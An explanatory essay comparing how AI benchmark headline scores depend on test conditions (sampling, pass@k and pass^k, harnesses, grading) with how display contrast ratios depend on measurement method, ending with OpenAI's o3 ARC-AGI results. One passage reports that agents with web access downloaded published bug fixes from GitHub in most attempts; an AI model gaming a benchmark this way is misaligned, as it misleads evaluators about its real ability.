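# Peak and everyday performance in AI evaluation: should a headline score be reported with its conditions?

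## What an AI test score depends on

AI developers and outside testers measure a language model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The public usually sees the result as one percentage, the headline score. That score depends on both the model and the test conditions, which are everything else that affects the score, from the number of tries to the strictness of the marking.

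Screen makers face a similar choice. A display's contrast ratio, the luminance of its brightest area divided by that of its darkest, can be far higher when measured across two separate images (dynamic contrast) than within one image (static contrast). A buyer who sees only the larger number may expect more contrast within a single image than the screen can produce.

For an AI system the corresponding pair is the peak score, reached under the most favourable conditions tried, and the everyday score, reached under the conditions in which most users meet the system. The conditions that separate the two are mainly these:

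- the number of attempts at each task
- the selection rule, which settles which of several answers counts
- the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions
- the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model computes before it answers
- the budget of money, time, steps or text
- the grader, whether a person, a program or another model
- the test setting, such as whether the model can reach the internet

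### Many attempts, one answer

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that fails a question may solve it on the next try. A tester who allows a hundred tries has to decide which answer counts. The tester can count the first answer, which is what a user who asks once would get, or take a majority vote and count the most common answer. If there is a verifier, such as a test suite or proof checker, that reliably distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the tester can check all hundred answers and keep any that passes.

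With the same hundred answers to each problem, the rule for choosing which one counts can change a score by tens of points. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex-S, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short Python problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability was chosen, and 77.5% when the choice was a sample that passed the problem's unit tests, small programs that check whether code does its job. So for about a third of the problems, the hundred samples included a working program, but the one with the highest average probability failed. For a smaller model in the same paper, the best randomness setting was low for one attempt and much higher for a hundred.

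Extra attempts raise a score far less when the final answer is chosen by vote than when any right answer counts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems with 100 samples per problem, and to 98.44% with 10,000. When the researchers picked the final answer by vote, or by a second model that scores answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap is narrower on trivia questions in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which reports 77.1% by vote and 87.9% if any right answer counts, with 32 samples per question.

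Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer to a question on 30% of tries and one particular wrong answer on 40%, a vote over many tries will almost always pick the wrong answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the 198 hard science questions in GPQA Diamond for one small model and on 65.7% for another. Voting helps when a model's most frequent answer is usually right. xAI launched Grok 3 with a score of 93.3 on a 2025 mathematics competition, which Data Phoenix reported in *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) came from a vote over 64 attempts at each question. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored 77.3. The smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82 on single attempts and 90.8 by vote, so which of the two models looks better depends on the scoring rule.

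Which scoring rule suits a reader depends on whether they will have a way to check answers. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) treats picking any right answer as practical only where something can check the answers, as in coding with a given set of tests, and uses a vote elsewhere. Chen and colleagues raised the same point about autocomplete, where a programmer who wants one suggestion has no unit tests ready for it.

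### Harness, effort, budget and marking

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files, and it needs a harness to do so. The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that researchers often present as advances in models.

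In later comparisons, the average effect of the harness looks small. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 current models in five harnesses on 100 everyday assistant tasks. Averages ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses and from 18.8% to 62.5% across models. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, the top-scoring harness, but it led the next one by only a hundredth of a point. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) also included plain reruns as a control, which most such comparisons lack. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness.

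But a headline score belongs to one model, and an average effect near zero can include large effects on single models. In ShellBench, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in one harness and 53.2% in another. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in one harness and trailed it by 7.6 in another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Devstral-2 on 500 programming tasks, ten times in each of two harnesses, and got averages of 63.5% and 34.9%. Identical runs differed by only 2.2 to 6.0 points, so chance does not explain that gap. There is therefore good reason to name the harness, although no harness seems to be best in general. The effect depends on the pairing of model and harness, so results from other models are a poor guide to it.

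The effect of reasoning effort varies just as much between models. In ShellBench, going from the lowest to the highest setting raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 29.8% to 48.9% and the three leading models' scores by 2.9 to 4.2 points, but lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's by 4.1 points. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in earlier models on a measure that requires success in all three of three attempts. More reasoning added 23.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at most 3.7 for GPT-5.4.

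The budget can matter as much as the score. In ShellBench, an attempt cost an estimated $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and their average scores were 1.1 points apart. Caps on length can also lower scores. Liu and Han found that one harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others with a particular model, and linked the gap to replies that hit the output limit and that the harness did not continue. They also discarded early runs with web access and cut off the network, because two families of models had downloaded the published fix from GitHub, the source of the original bug reports, in 71% of their attempts.

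A score also depends on how the work is graded. One ShellBench task requires choosing a restaurant that suits every guest at a dinner and naming the files that support the choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they left out a source. The pass rate is 28.6% under this rubric, but would be about 98% if only the choice of restaurant counted. Grading can also be inconsistent. When the model used as the judge graded the same 40 submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Graders can also miss problems. In Claw-Eval, an ordinary model judge missed 44% of the safety violations found by a fuller check of the agents' recorded actions.

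### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures describe performance over repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the average chance of success on a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. All k succeed with probability p^k, which is pass^k. A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the average of that metric over its tasks.

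Chen and colleagues, who credit the pass@k metric to Kulal and colleagues (2019), supplied the estimator now in general use. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated shop and airline customers. They consider pass@k suited to discovering solutions, where good checks exist and one success is enough, and pass^k suited to work such as customer service, where the same request has to be handled correctly every time.

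If an agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task, its chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 0.7³, or 34.3%. El Filali and Bedar (2026), who use this example in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, call pass^k the true measure of readiness for agents that work without a human in the loop. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat pass@1 as central because a user wants the task done without having to ask again. Both positions are reasonable, since pass@1 suits a person with one request and pass^k is more useful to a company that will run the same job many times. Neither pass@k nor pass^k means much without its k, because with enough attempts pass^k falls to near zero for any agent with some chance of failure on every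 task, and pass@k rises to near 100% for any agent with some chance of success on every task.

Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 50%. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: always or never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B: even odds on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

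Someone with a verifier and time for retries should prefer B, which will complete most of the list, but A is better for someone who needs to know in advance which jobs are safe to hand over.

Pass@1 alone cannot distinguish the two agents because it is the mean of the success probabilities over the tasks, and that mean is the same whether every probability is one half or they are split evenly between zero and one. Pass@k and pass^k average a curved function of each probability, so they change with the spread. If attempts are independent, an agent with a pass@1 of 50% must have a pass@3 between 50% and 87.5%, and a pass^3 between 12.5% and 50%. Agents A and B are at opposite ends of these ranges. Real agents fall between the limits for their own pass@1, as GPT-6 Astra did in ShellBench with 62.5% on pass@1, 75.1% on pass@3 and 48.8% on pass^3.

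A published pass@1 is not enough to calculate pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for a pass@1 of 35%. Its pass^3 is 13.4%, calculated by cubing each task's success rate before averaging, whereas cubing the 35% average gives only 4.3%.

### Estimating the measures from a few runs

In practice nobody knows p. A tester runs each task n times and counts c successes. The estimate of pass@1 for the task is c/n, and the other two estimates are:

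- pass@k: 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose a group of k runs out of n, and each group represents one way k attempts might go. Of these groups, C(n−c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they average out to the true value over many repetitions of the whole test.

A single estimate can still be far off. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the formula for pass^8 gives C(8, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power gives 16.8%, more than seven times as much. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2.2% figure, while El Filali and Bedar define pass^k as (c/n)^k, which would give 16.8%.

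Agarwal and colleagues read the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Ten runs are too few to support that reading. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 80%, so its true pass^8 is 16.8%. Ten runs could then turn out as follows.

| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate | (c/n)^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
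| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all outcomes | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimate is 0% or 2.2% in more than six tests out of ten and 100% in about one out of nine, so it is correct only on average. The shortcut (c/n)^8 equals the true value when the agent succeeds exactly 8 times, but on average it is almost 12 points too high.

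Milletarì and Kundu attribute this upward bias to the shape of the curve. The eighth power is convex, meaning it climbs more steeply as the success rate rises, so a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The shortcut is also equivalent to drawing eight of the ten runs with replacement, so one success can count several times. For pass@k the curve bends the other way, so the matching shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, comes out too low on average.

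On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the bias is a bigger problem than the noise, because noise largely averages out across tasks and bias does not. More runs per task reduce both. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100, which was feasible for short programs. Koc and colleagues, whose agents worked through folders of files, made three attempts per task at each setting. Extra runs cannot replace extra tasks, however. In a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu calculated a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 7.3 points for performance on the wider population of tasks. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of only 2.5 points.

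## Static and dynamic contrast on screens and projectors

A screen's static and dynamic contrast come from two different tests. To measure static contrast, a tester displays a single image, usually a checkerboard of eight white and eight black rectangles, and measures the brightness of each rectangle. The average white reading divided by the average black reading is the ANSI (American National Standards Institute) contrast.

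To measure dynamic contrast, the tester fills the whole screen with white and takes a reading, then does the same with black. Reviewers call this the full-on/full-off test. It usually gives a higher ratio than the checkerboard test, even on a device with no special features, because a fully black image has no white squares to add stray light. The projector maker Barco explains in *ANSI Contrast* that some of the light meant for the checkerboard's white squares reflects off the room or scatters inside the projector and lands on the black ones.

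The meaning of "static" varies more than these definitions suggest. Some texts use it for any contrast measured after the screen has reached a steady state, even when the white and the black came from separate images. Secrets of Home Theater and High Fidelity, a home-cinema review site, uses "static on/off" for a full-on/full-off test in which the lamp and the lens opening stay fixed. A "static" figure on a data sheet may therefore come from two images.

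### How dimming raises the ratio

A liquid-crystal display (LCD) has a backlight behind a panel of pixels, which open to let light through and close to block it. Closed pixels leak a little. Suppose that with the backlight at full power, white measures 500 candelas per square metre (cd/m², the standard unit of luminance) and black measures 0.5. The panel's own contrast, known as its native contrast, is then 1,000:1. Now add a feature that dims the backlight when the picture is dark:

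1. The tester displays full white. The backlight stays at full power, and the reading is 500.
2. The tester displays full black. The display detects that nothing in the image is bright and cuts the backlight to a tenth, so the leak falls to 0.05.
3. Dividing 500 by 0.05 gives a dynamic contrast of 10,000:1.
4. The tester displays a checkerboard. Cutting the backlight to a tenth would reduce white to 50 and black to 0.05, which is still 1,000:1, and would spoil the white squares. The display leaves the backlight alone, and the ratio stays at 1,000:1.

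If the display switches off the backlight for a black image, the black reading is close to zero and the contrast ratio has practically no upper limit. The projector maker Christie warns in *Improving Giant Screen images* (2020) that some projectors do this, and that the resulting figure is technically accurate but does not represent actual performance.

Projectors get the same effect by dimming a laser or LED light source, or by partly closing an iris, a mechanical opening in the light path. These features often come with tone mapping, which brightens parts of the picture to make up for the dimmer light.

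Dimming can still improve the contrast within a single image if the image contains no full white. If the display described above shows a scene whose brightest object is a candle at 50 cd/m², the contrast between the candle and black is 100:1 without dimming. If the display cuts the backlight to a tenth and lets ten times as large a share of it through the candle's pixels, the candle stays at 50 cd/m², black falls to 0.05 cd/m², and the contrast rises to 1,000:1, the panel's maximum.

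To get past that limit, a screen has to control the brightness of different parts of the picture separately. TFTCentral's *VESA Improve DisplayHDR Certification Criteria Including Positive Changes to HDR 400 Tier* distinguishes several kinds of LCD backlight. A backlight that dims as a single unit doesn't increase the contrast within a single frame. Edge lighting typically has 8 to 32 zones that dim separately, which helps a little, and a grid of lights behind the panel can have more than a thousand zones. In an OLED (organic light-emitting diode) screen, each pixel makes its own light and can switch off completely.

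### What RTINGS found on projectors

RTINGS, which tests consumer electronics, tried and failed to develop a standard test for projectors' dynamic modes, the settings that turn such dimming on (Messiaen, *The Challenges Of Testing Dynamic Contrast On Projectors*, January 2026). It already had a method for measuring native contrast, which Jourdenais describes in *Our Picture Quality Tests*. The projector stands in a room lined with black velvet and shines on a grid of nine light sensors where the screen would normally be. It displays white patches on a black background, with white covering from 50% of the picture down to 0.1%.

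RTINGS ran these patterns on two projectors with dynamic mode off and on, and added the full-on/full-off test.

| White area of the image | Valerion VisionMaster Pro 2, off | Valerion, on | Epson Home Cinema 5050UB, off | Epson, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 534:1 | 537:1 | 556:1 | 554:1 |
| 10% | 1,222:1 | 1,232:1 | 1,425:1 | 1,427:1 |
| 1% | 1,670:1 | 1,680:1 | 2,063:1 | 2,111:1 |
| 0.1% | 1,714:1 | 2,063:1 | 2,155:1 | 2,150:1 |
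| Full white, then full black | 1,766:1 | 15,330:1 | 2,232:1 | 7,049:1 |

Dynamic mode multiplied the Valerion's full-on/full-off contrast by almost nine but changed its half-white result by less than 1%. The Epson had higher contrast in every single-image pattern, in both modes, but a buyer who compared the full-on/full-off figures with dynamic mode on would think the Valerion's contrast was more than twice as high.

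Even the full-on/full-off figures differ within the same article. Outside the table, Messiaen reports 3,555:1 for the same Epson model with the automatic iris off and more than 32,000:1 with it on. White measured 320 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface), and closing the iris lowered black from 0.09 lux to less than 0.01. Messiaen does not explain why these ratios differ from those in the table, but when black is this dark, a tiny change in its level changes the ratio a lot. A black level of 0.02 lux instead of 0.01 would halve it.

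The single-image results puzzled the testers, who could see dynamic mode improving dark scenes in real films. The white patches were responsible, because any area of full white larger than a few pixels switched the feature off or heavily constrained it, even when white covered only a thousandth of the picture. The same thing happened with a more natural test image, a man at the bright mouth of a dark cave. The cave mouth reached full white, and the Epson's contrast was about 1,720:1 with the iris feature on or off.

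RTINGS then tested a forest-fire sequence from the film *Civil War*, overlaying a small black patch and a small white one so that the sensors could measure both throughout the scene. With the white patch, the Epson's average contrast was 1,463:1 in native mode and 1,430:1 in dynamic mode. When the testers replaced the white patch with a mid-grey one, the dynamic contrast feature came on in the darker frames.

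| Mid-grey and black patches over the film scene | Dynamic mode off | Dynamic mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Average contrast | 284:1 | 291:1 |
| Highest contrast | 395:1 | 592:1 |
| Lowest contrast | 57:1 | 56:1 |

The highest reading rose by 50% but the average by only about 3%, because the bright flames limited the feature for much of the scene. Messiaen adds that the improvement in the darker frames was visible and made the film better to watch. This scene was a fire at night, and one without flames might well have shown a larger average gain.

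A published test could not simply replace white patches with grey ones. On this projector, mid-grey gives off only about a fifth as much light as white, so all the ratios are much lower. A reader who saw a grey-patch ratio of 291:1 for dynamic mode beside a white-patch native ratio of 1,463:1 could conclude that dynamic mode made the picture worse.

A last experiment shows what the Epson was doing. The testers put a patch covering 1% of the picture on a black background and lowered the patch's signal step by step from white to black. The table gives the light from the patch and from the background in lux, and their ratio.

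| Patch signal | Dynamic mode off | Ratio | Dynamic mode on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (white) | 551 and 0.28 | 1,968:1 | 559 and 0.28 | 1,996:1 |
| 90% | 433 and 0.28 | 1,546:1 | 458 and 0.25 | 1,832:1 |
| 75% | 285 and 0.28 | 1,018:1 | 317 and 0.18 | 1,761:1 |
| 60% | 166 and 0.28 | 593:1 | 184 and 0.10 | 1,840:1 |
| 50% | 108 and 0.28 | 386:1 | 94.4 and 0.07 | 1,349:1 |
| 25% | 22.8 and 0.27 | 84:1 | 13.6 and 0.05 | 272:1 |

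This is the candle example on a real projector. At a signal of 60%, dynamic mode tripled the contrast within a single image. But the contrast didn't exceed, at any patch setting, the roughly 2,000:1 that the projector reaches with a white patch and dynamic mode off. Some of the gain also reduced accuracy. At 75%, the patch was 11% brighter than with dynamic mode off, for the same signal.

So the white-patch patterns give accurate results only for pictures with a bright highlight. RTINGS could perhaps have published results for several grey levels, but it had no fair way to measure the side effects of dynamic modes. These modes can make a scene's brightness visibly rise and fall, which reviewers call pumping, and can turn shadow detail into solid black. An iris also takes time to move. The testers could provoke such faults with particular scenes, but they could not learn from this how often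 a viewer would see them.

The advertised ratios don't predict these faults. Anker claims a dynamic contrast of 56,000:1 for its Nebula X1, and Valerion 50,000:1 for its VisionMaster Max. In the same clip from *Stranger Things*, the Anker had distracting shifts in brightness and colour, and the Valerion had no visible faults. RTINGS left dynamic contrast out of that version of its test programme, and didn't add a test for it when it overhauled the programme in July 2026.

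### Does only static contrast matter?

Jourdenais says full-on/full-off contrast doesn't matter, calling it mostly a marketing metric that does not reflect real-world performance. The reviewer in The Smart Home Hookup's *Premium Projectors 2026* found that a projector like the Titan Noir Max can measure well over 1,000,000:1 in dynamic mode, but put the odds of seeing that in real content at "basically zero".

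Home-cinema enthusiasts have long argued that this goes too far. Secrets of Home Theater and High Fidelity treats the two measurements as opposite ends of a range. The checkerboard test measures how badly stray light washes out a bright picture, and the full-on/full-off test measures how dark the projector's black can get. Most real images are somewhere in between. The site illustrates this with estimates for two imaginary projectors. Projector A has a contrast of 8,000:1 on the full-on/full-off test and 100:1 on the checkerboard, while Projector B has 2,000:1 on full-on/full-off and 500:1 on the checkerboard.

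| Image | Projector A | Projector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey and black checkerboard, whole screen | 64:1 | 111:1 |
| Dark grey and black checkerboard, whole screen | 49:1 | 40:1 |
| Mid-grey and black checkerboard, a fifth of the screen | 272:1 | 260:1 |

B has higher contrast in the brightest of these images and A in the two darker ones, so neither has higher static contrast in general. A's lead in the darker images is small given that its full-on/full-off figure is four times B's, but its checkerboard figure is also only a fifth of B's.

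A rough formula explains the pattern. The black areas of a picture receive a fixed leak of light, which is there even when the whole image is black, and stray light in proportion to how much of the picture is white. If F is the full-on/full-off contrast, A is the white share of the picture and s measures how much light goes astray, then:

contrast within the image ≈ 1 / (1/F + s × A)

For the Epson with dynamic mode off, F is 2,232, and the half-white result of 556:1 gives an s of about 0.0027. The formula then predicts 1,393:1 for a picture that is 10% white and 1,715:1 for one that is 5% white. RTINGS measured 1,425:1 and 1,722:1. Contrast approaches F as A shrinks towards zero, so the native full-on/full-off figure is a good guide to how a small bright object will look against black, and a checkerboard figure is a poor one. Christie makes the same case for planetariums, where stars may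 fill about 1% of the dome. It also cites a Kodak finding that an average outdoor scene reflects about 18% of the light, well below the 50% of a checkerboard.

Christie and Barco both sell projectors, and each has an interest in the measurement that favours its own products. But RTINGS's data support the argument for the native figure, and Jourdenais's "It doesn't" is too strong. The argument doesn't apply to the figure with dynamic mode on. If it did, the Valerion's contrast would approach 15,330:1 as the white area shrank, but it was still 2,063:1 with only 0.1% of the picture white. The higher figure applies when the picture is completely or almost completely black, as in a fade between scenes.

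Messiaen points out that for those moments the black level is more useful than any ratio. A fall from 0.09 lux to less than 0.01 means that a black screen will be at least nine times darker. Despite the blunt verdict, Jourdenais also considers the full-on/full-off test useful for showing how much a dynamic system can darken the blacks in very dark scenes. RTINGS publishes the results with the feature off and on, but leaves both out of its main contrast score.

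For most films, static contrast is the better guide. *An Analysis of System Contrast in Digital Cinema Auditoriums* (2016) notes that a typical movie frame contains both bright highlights and deep blacks, which introduces effects that are absent from a full black image, such as glare in the lens and light reflected from the audience. However, very dim projectors can score well on static contrast simply because their black is so dark. Jourdenais reports in *Test Bench 1.0* (July 2026) that RTINGS had been giving some of them misleadingly strong results, and that it now adjusts the ratios for the projector's light output.

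### The effect of room light

All of these figures assume a dark room. In a lit room the screen reflects some light back at the viewer, and the reflection adds equally to white and black. It makes little difference to white, but can be hundreds of times brighter than the black of a good screen. Chen, Tan and Wu (2017), in *Ambient contrast ratio of LCDs and OLED displays*, use this formula:

ambient contrast = (white + reflection) / (black + reflection)

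The reflection is the room's illuminance in lux, divided by π and multiplied by the share of light that the screen reflects.

A well-known example is Sony's XEL-1, an early OLED television with an 11-inch screen. Sony's specification, reposted as ManualsHive's *XEL-1 11" OLED TV*, lists a contrast ratio "greater than 1 million to 1". The figures usually quoted for lit rooms are about 350:1 in a living room at 100 lux and about 120:1 in an office at 300 lux. Both ratios are plausible under the formula. If the screen reflects 1.5% of the light, as Chen, Tan and Wu assume for a television with an anti-reflection coating, 100 lux adds 0.48 cd/m² to every part of the picture. A white of 167 cd/m² would then give about 350:1, and tripling the room light would cut the ratio to about a third.

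Measurements on phones show that a very high contrast ratio measured in a dark room can be of little benefit in a lit room. Chen, Tan and Wu checked their formula against tests by the company DisplayMate, which lit each phone at 314 lux.

| Phone | Screen | Full white, cd/m² | Contrast in the dark | Contrast at 314 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone X | OLED | 634 | infinite | 141:1 |
| iPhone 7 | LCD | 602 | 1,762:1 | 137:1 |
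| Galaxy Note 8 | OLED | 423 | infinite | 92:1 |

The two iPhones have nearly the same contrast in this light, and the older one easily beats the Galaxy because its white is brighter. For televisions, the researchers calculated that an LCD with a peak of 1,500 cd/m² and a native contrast of 5,000:1 has higher contrast than an 800 cd/m² OLED once the room is brighter than 72 lux. That threshold is based on 2017 brightness levels and will have moved since.

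Even the ambient ratio only approximates what people see. In viewing experiments, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Display contrast effect and perception research of Mini LED and OLED TV*, found that it did not match perceived contrast. If its white was bright enough, a Mini LED television (an LCD with many small lights behind the panel) could look similar to an OLED television in the dark, at 100 lux and at 450 lux. They conclude that describing perceived contrast also requires the actual brightness of the white and the black.

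### Attaching conditions to a number

The simplest remedy is to print both ratios and label them. Sound & Vision's *BENQ HT9060 DLP Projector Review Test Bench* gives the projector's full-on/full-off contrast in one line, as "836:1 native and 3,770:1 dynamic (Smart Eco mode)". For monitors and laptops, the Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA), an industry body, has gone further. It runs DisplayHDR, a certification scheme for high-dynamic-range screens, which are meant to display brighter highlights and deeper blacks than ordinary ones. Certification is voluntary, unlike the US rule that fixes test conditions for advertised amplifier power.

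A DisplayHDR badge carries a single number, such as 400 or 1000, which is the minimum brightness of a small white patch in cd/m². VESA's *Summary of DisplayHDR Specs under CTS 1.2* sets out what else a screen must do to earn it. These are some of the requirements for LCDs in version 1.2, which VESA published in May 2024:

| Requirement | DisplayHDR 400 | DisplayHDR 600 | DisplayHDR 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
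| White patch on 8% of the screen, cd/m² | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Full-screen white, brief flash, cd/m² | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Full-screen white, long duration, cd/m² | 320 | 350 | 600 |
| Contrast within one image | 1,300:1 | 8,000:1 | 30,000:1 |
| Dimming between two images | 12 stops | 13 stops | 14 stops |
| Greatest change allowed in the flicker test | 13% | 13% | 10% |

The three brightness tests correspond to different uses. The flash test represents a brief event such as an explosion in a film or game, and the long-duration test represents a bright image that stays on the screen. A screen can earn the 1000 badge with a sustained full-screen brightness of only 600 cd/m². OLED screens have a separate series of badges called True Black, in which the 1000 badge requires only 500 cd/m² across the full screen, even for a flash. In both series the badge shows the peak figure, but anyone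 can look up the lower ones.

VESA tests contrast both within one image and between two. The two-image test divides the white of a bright patch by the black in a dim checkerboard. The checkerboard's grey squares reach only 5 cd/m², so a display can dim its whole backlight, which could help it pass this test but not the one-image test. VESA states the two-image result in stops, each of which is a doubling. The 1000 tier requires 14 stops, or 16,384:1, which is lower than the 30,000:1 required within one image, although the test patterns differ and the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Smith (2024), in *VESA Rolls Out DisplayHDR 1.2 Spec*, describes the one-image test as a replacement for an older two-image one, but VESA's table includes both kinds.

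VESA also had to fix test patterns that displays could exploit. The old brightness test used a white square on a completely black background. Smith explains that this let displays do well by turning off large parts of their backlight, which real content rarely allows. RTINGS had the opposite problem, a pattern that prevented dimming altogether. In version 1.2, VESA made the white square slightly smaller and added a "star field" of grey dots that keeps all or nearly all of the backlight on. The single-image contrast test for the 1000 tier and above puts a white border around the picture, which defeats screens lit only from the edge.

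The flicker test addresses one of the side effects that RTINGS could not find a fair way to measure. A tester displays a dim grey patch, switches bright subtitles on and off at the bottom of the screen, and checks how much the patch changes. On a screen with poor dimming, switching the subtitles makes the rest of the picture brighten and darken. A second test requires an LCD to go from black to its maximum brightness within eight frames. Both tests use fixed patterns, so a screen could pass them and still show unwanted brightness changes in some film scenes.

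The badge leaves out one important condition, the version of the test. TFTCentral notes that a screen certified under the older, weaker rules carries the same "DisplayHDR 400" label as one that meets version 1.2. VESA (2024) allowed new monitors to use the old rules until the end of May 2025, and laptops until May 2026. Unless the manufacturer chooses to print the version, a buyer has to check VESA's online database to find it.

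## OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles

A model's name, like a DisplayHDR badge, may not show that the version has changed. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3 with a record score on a set of visual puzzles. The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different model, and its best official score on the same puzzles was 34.5 points below the highest score from December.

### The December 2024 test

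The puzzles belong to ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows usually three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and no puzzle requires language or specialist knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

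OpenAI invited ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, to test an early version of o3, now known as o3-preview. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results on 400 public puzzles and 100 "semi-private" ones, which ARC Prize does not publish but sends to the companies' servers during tests. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model with 6 samples per puzzle and again with 1,024.

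| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens (word fragments) used, semi-private | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle, semi-private | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle, semi-private | $26 | $4,560 |

The second setting used about 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 points higher on the semi-private puzzles. Dividing the total tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so the extra compute went to more samples rather than longer ones.

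ARC-AGI-1 allows only two attempts at each test grid, so the system had to narrow its samples to at most two answers without knowing which were right. How it did so is unclear, and ARC Prize could only speculate that a second model judged the candidate lines of reasoning. Because the 87.5% depends on this selection, it is not a pass@1,024 score, and it is a much better guide to what a user could get than pass@1,024 would be.

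Only the 75.7% run qualified for the public leaderboard, which had a spending limit of $10,000. ARC Prize reported both scores, noted the difference in compute, and required future results to include cost.

Training was another condition. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles are meant to teach the format and the basic concepts. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so its results can't show how much the training contributed.

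### Why the cost estimate changed

OpenAI never put o3-preview on sale, so every dollar figure for it is a token count multiplied by another model's price per token. In March 2025 ARC Prize adopted the price of o1-pro, an older, very expensive OpenAI model. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the $26 and $4,560 above.

One row of the published results seems not to have been updated in the second revision. It lists $66,772 for the 111 million tokens of the six-sample run on the public puzzles, or about $600 per million. At that rate, the six-sample run on the semi-private puzzles comes to about $200 per puzzle, the figure given in the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The run with 1,024 samples comes to about $34,000 per puzzle.

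So the estimated cost of the same run fell by a factor of 7.5 because the price list changed. At the o1-pro price, the 75.7% run would have cost about $20,000 and exceeded the $10,000 limit under which it had qualified. The token counts did not change, so they are worth reporting beside the dollar costs, although a token from a small model takes less computing than one from a large model.

### The o3 that customers received

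ARC Prize tested the released o3 within days of its launch and published the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On the semi-private puzzles, the model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium score was 22.7 points below the preview's result with 6 samples and 34.5 points below its result with 1,024.

The released o3 had no official score at high effort because it often timed out or failed to respond. It returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. That 82% falls between the preview's two scores, but if the unanswered puzzles were counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%, lower than the model's score at low effort.

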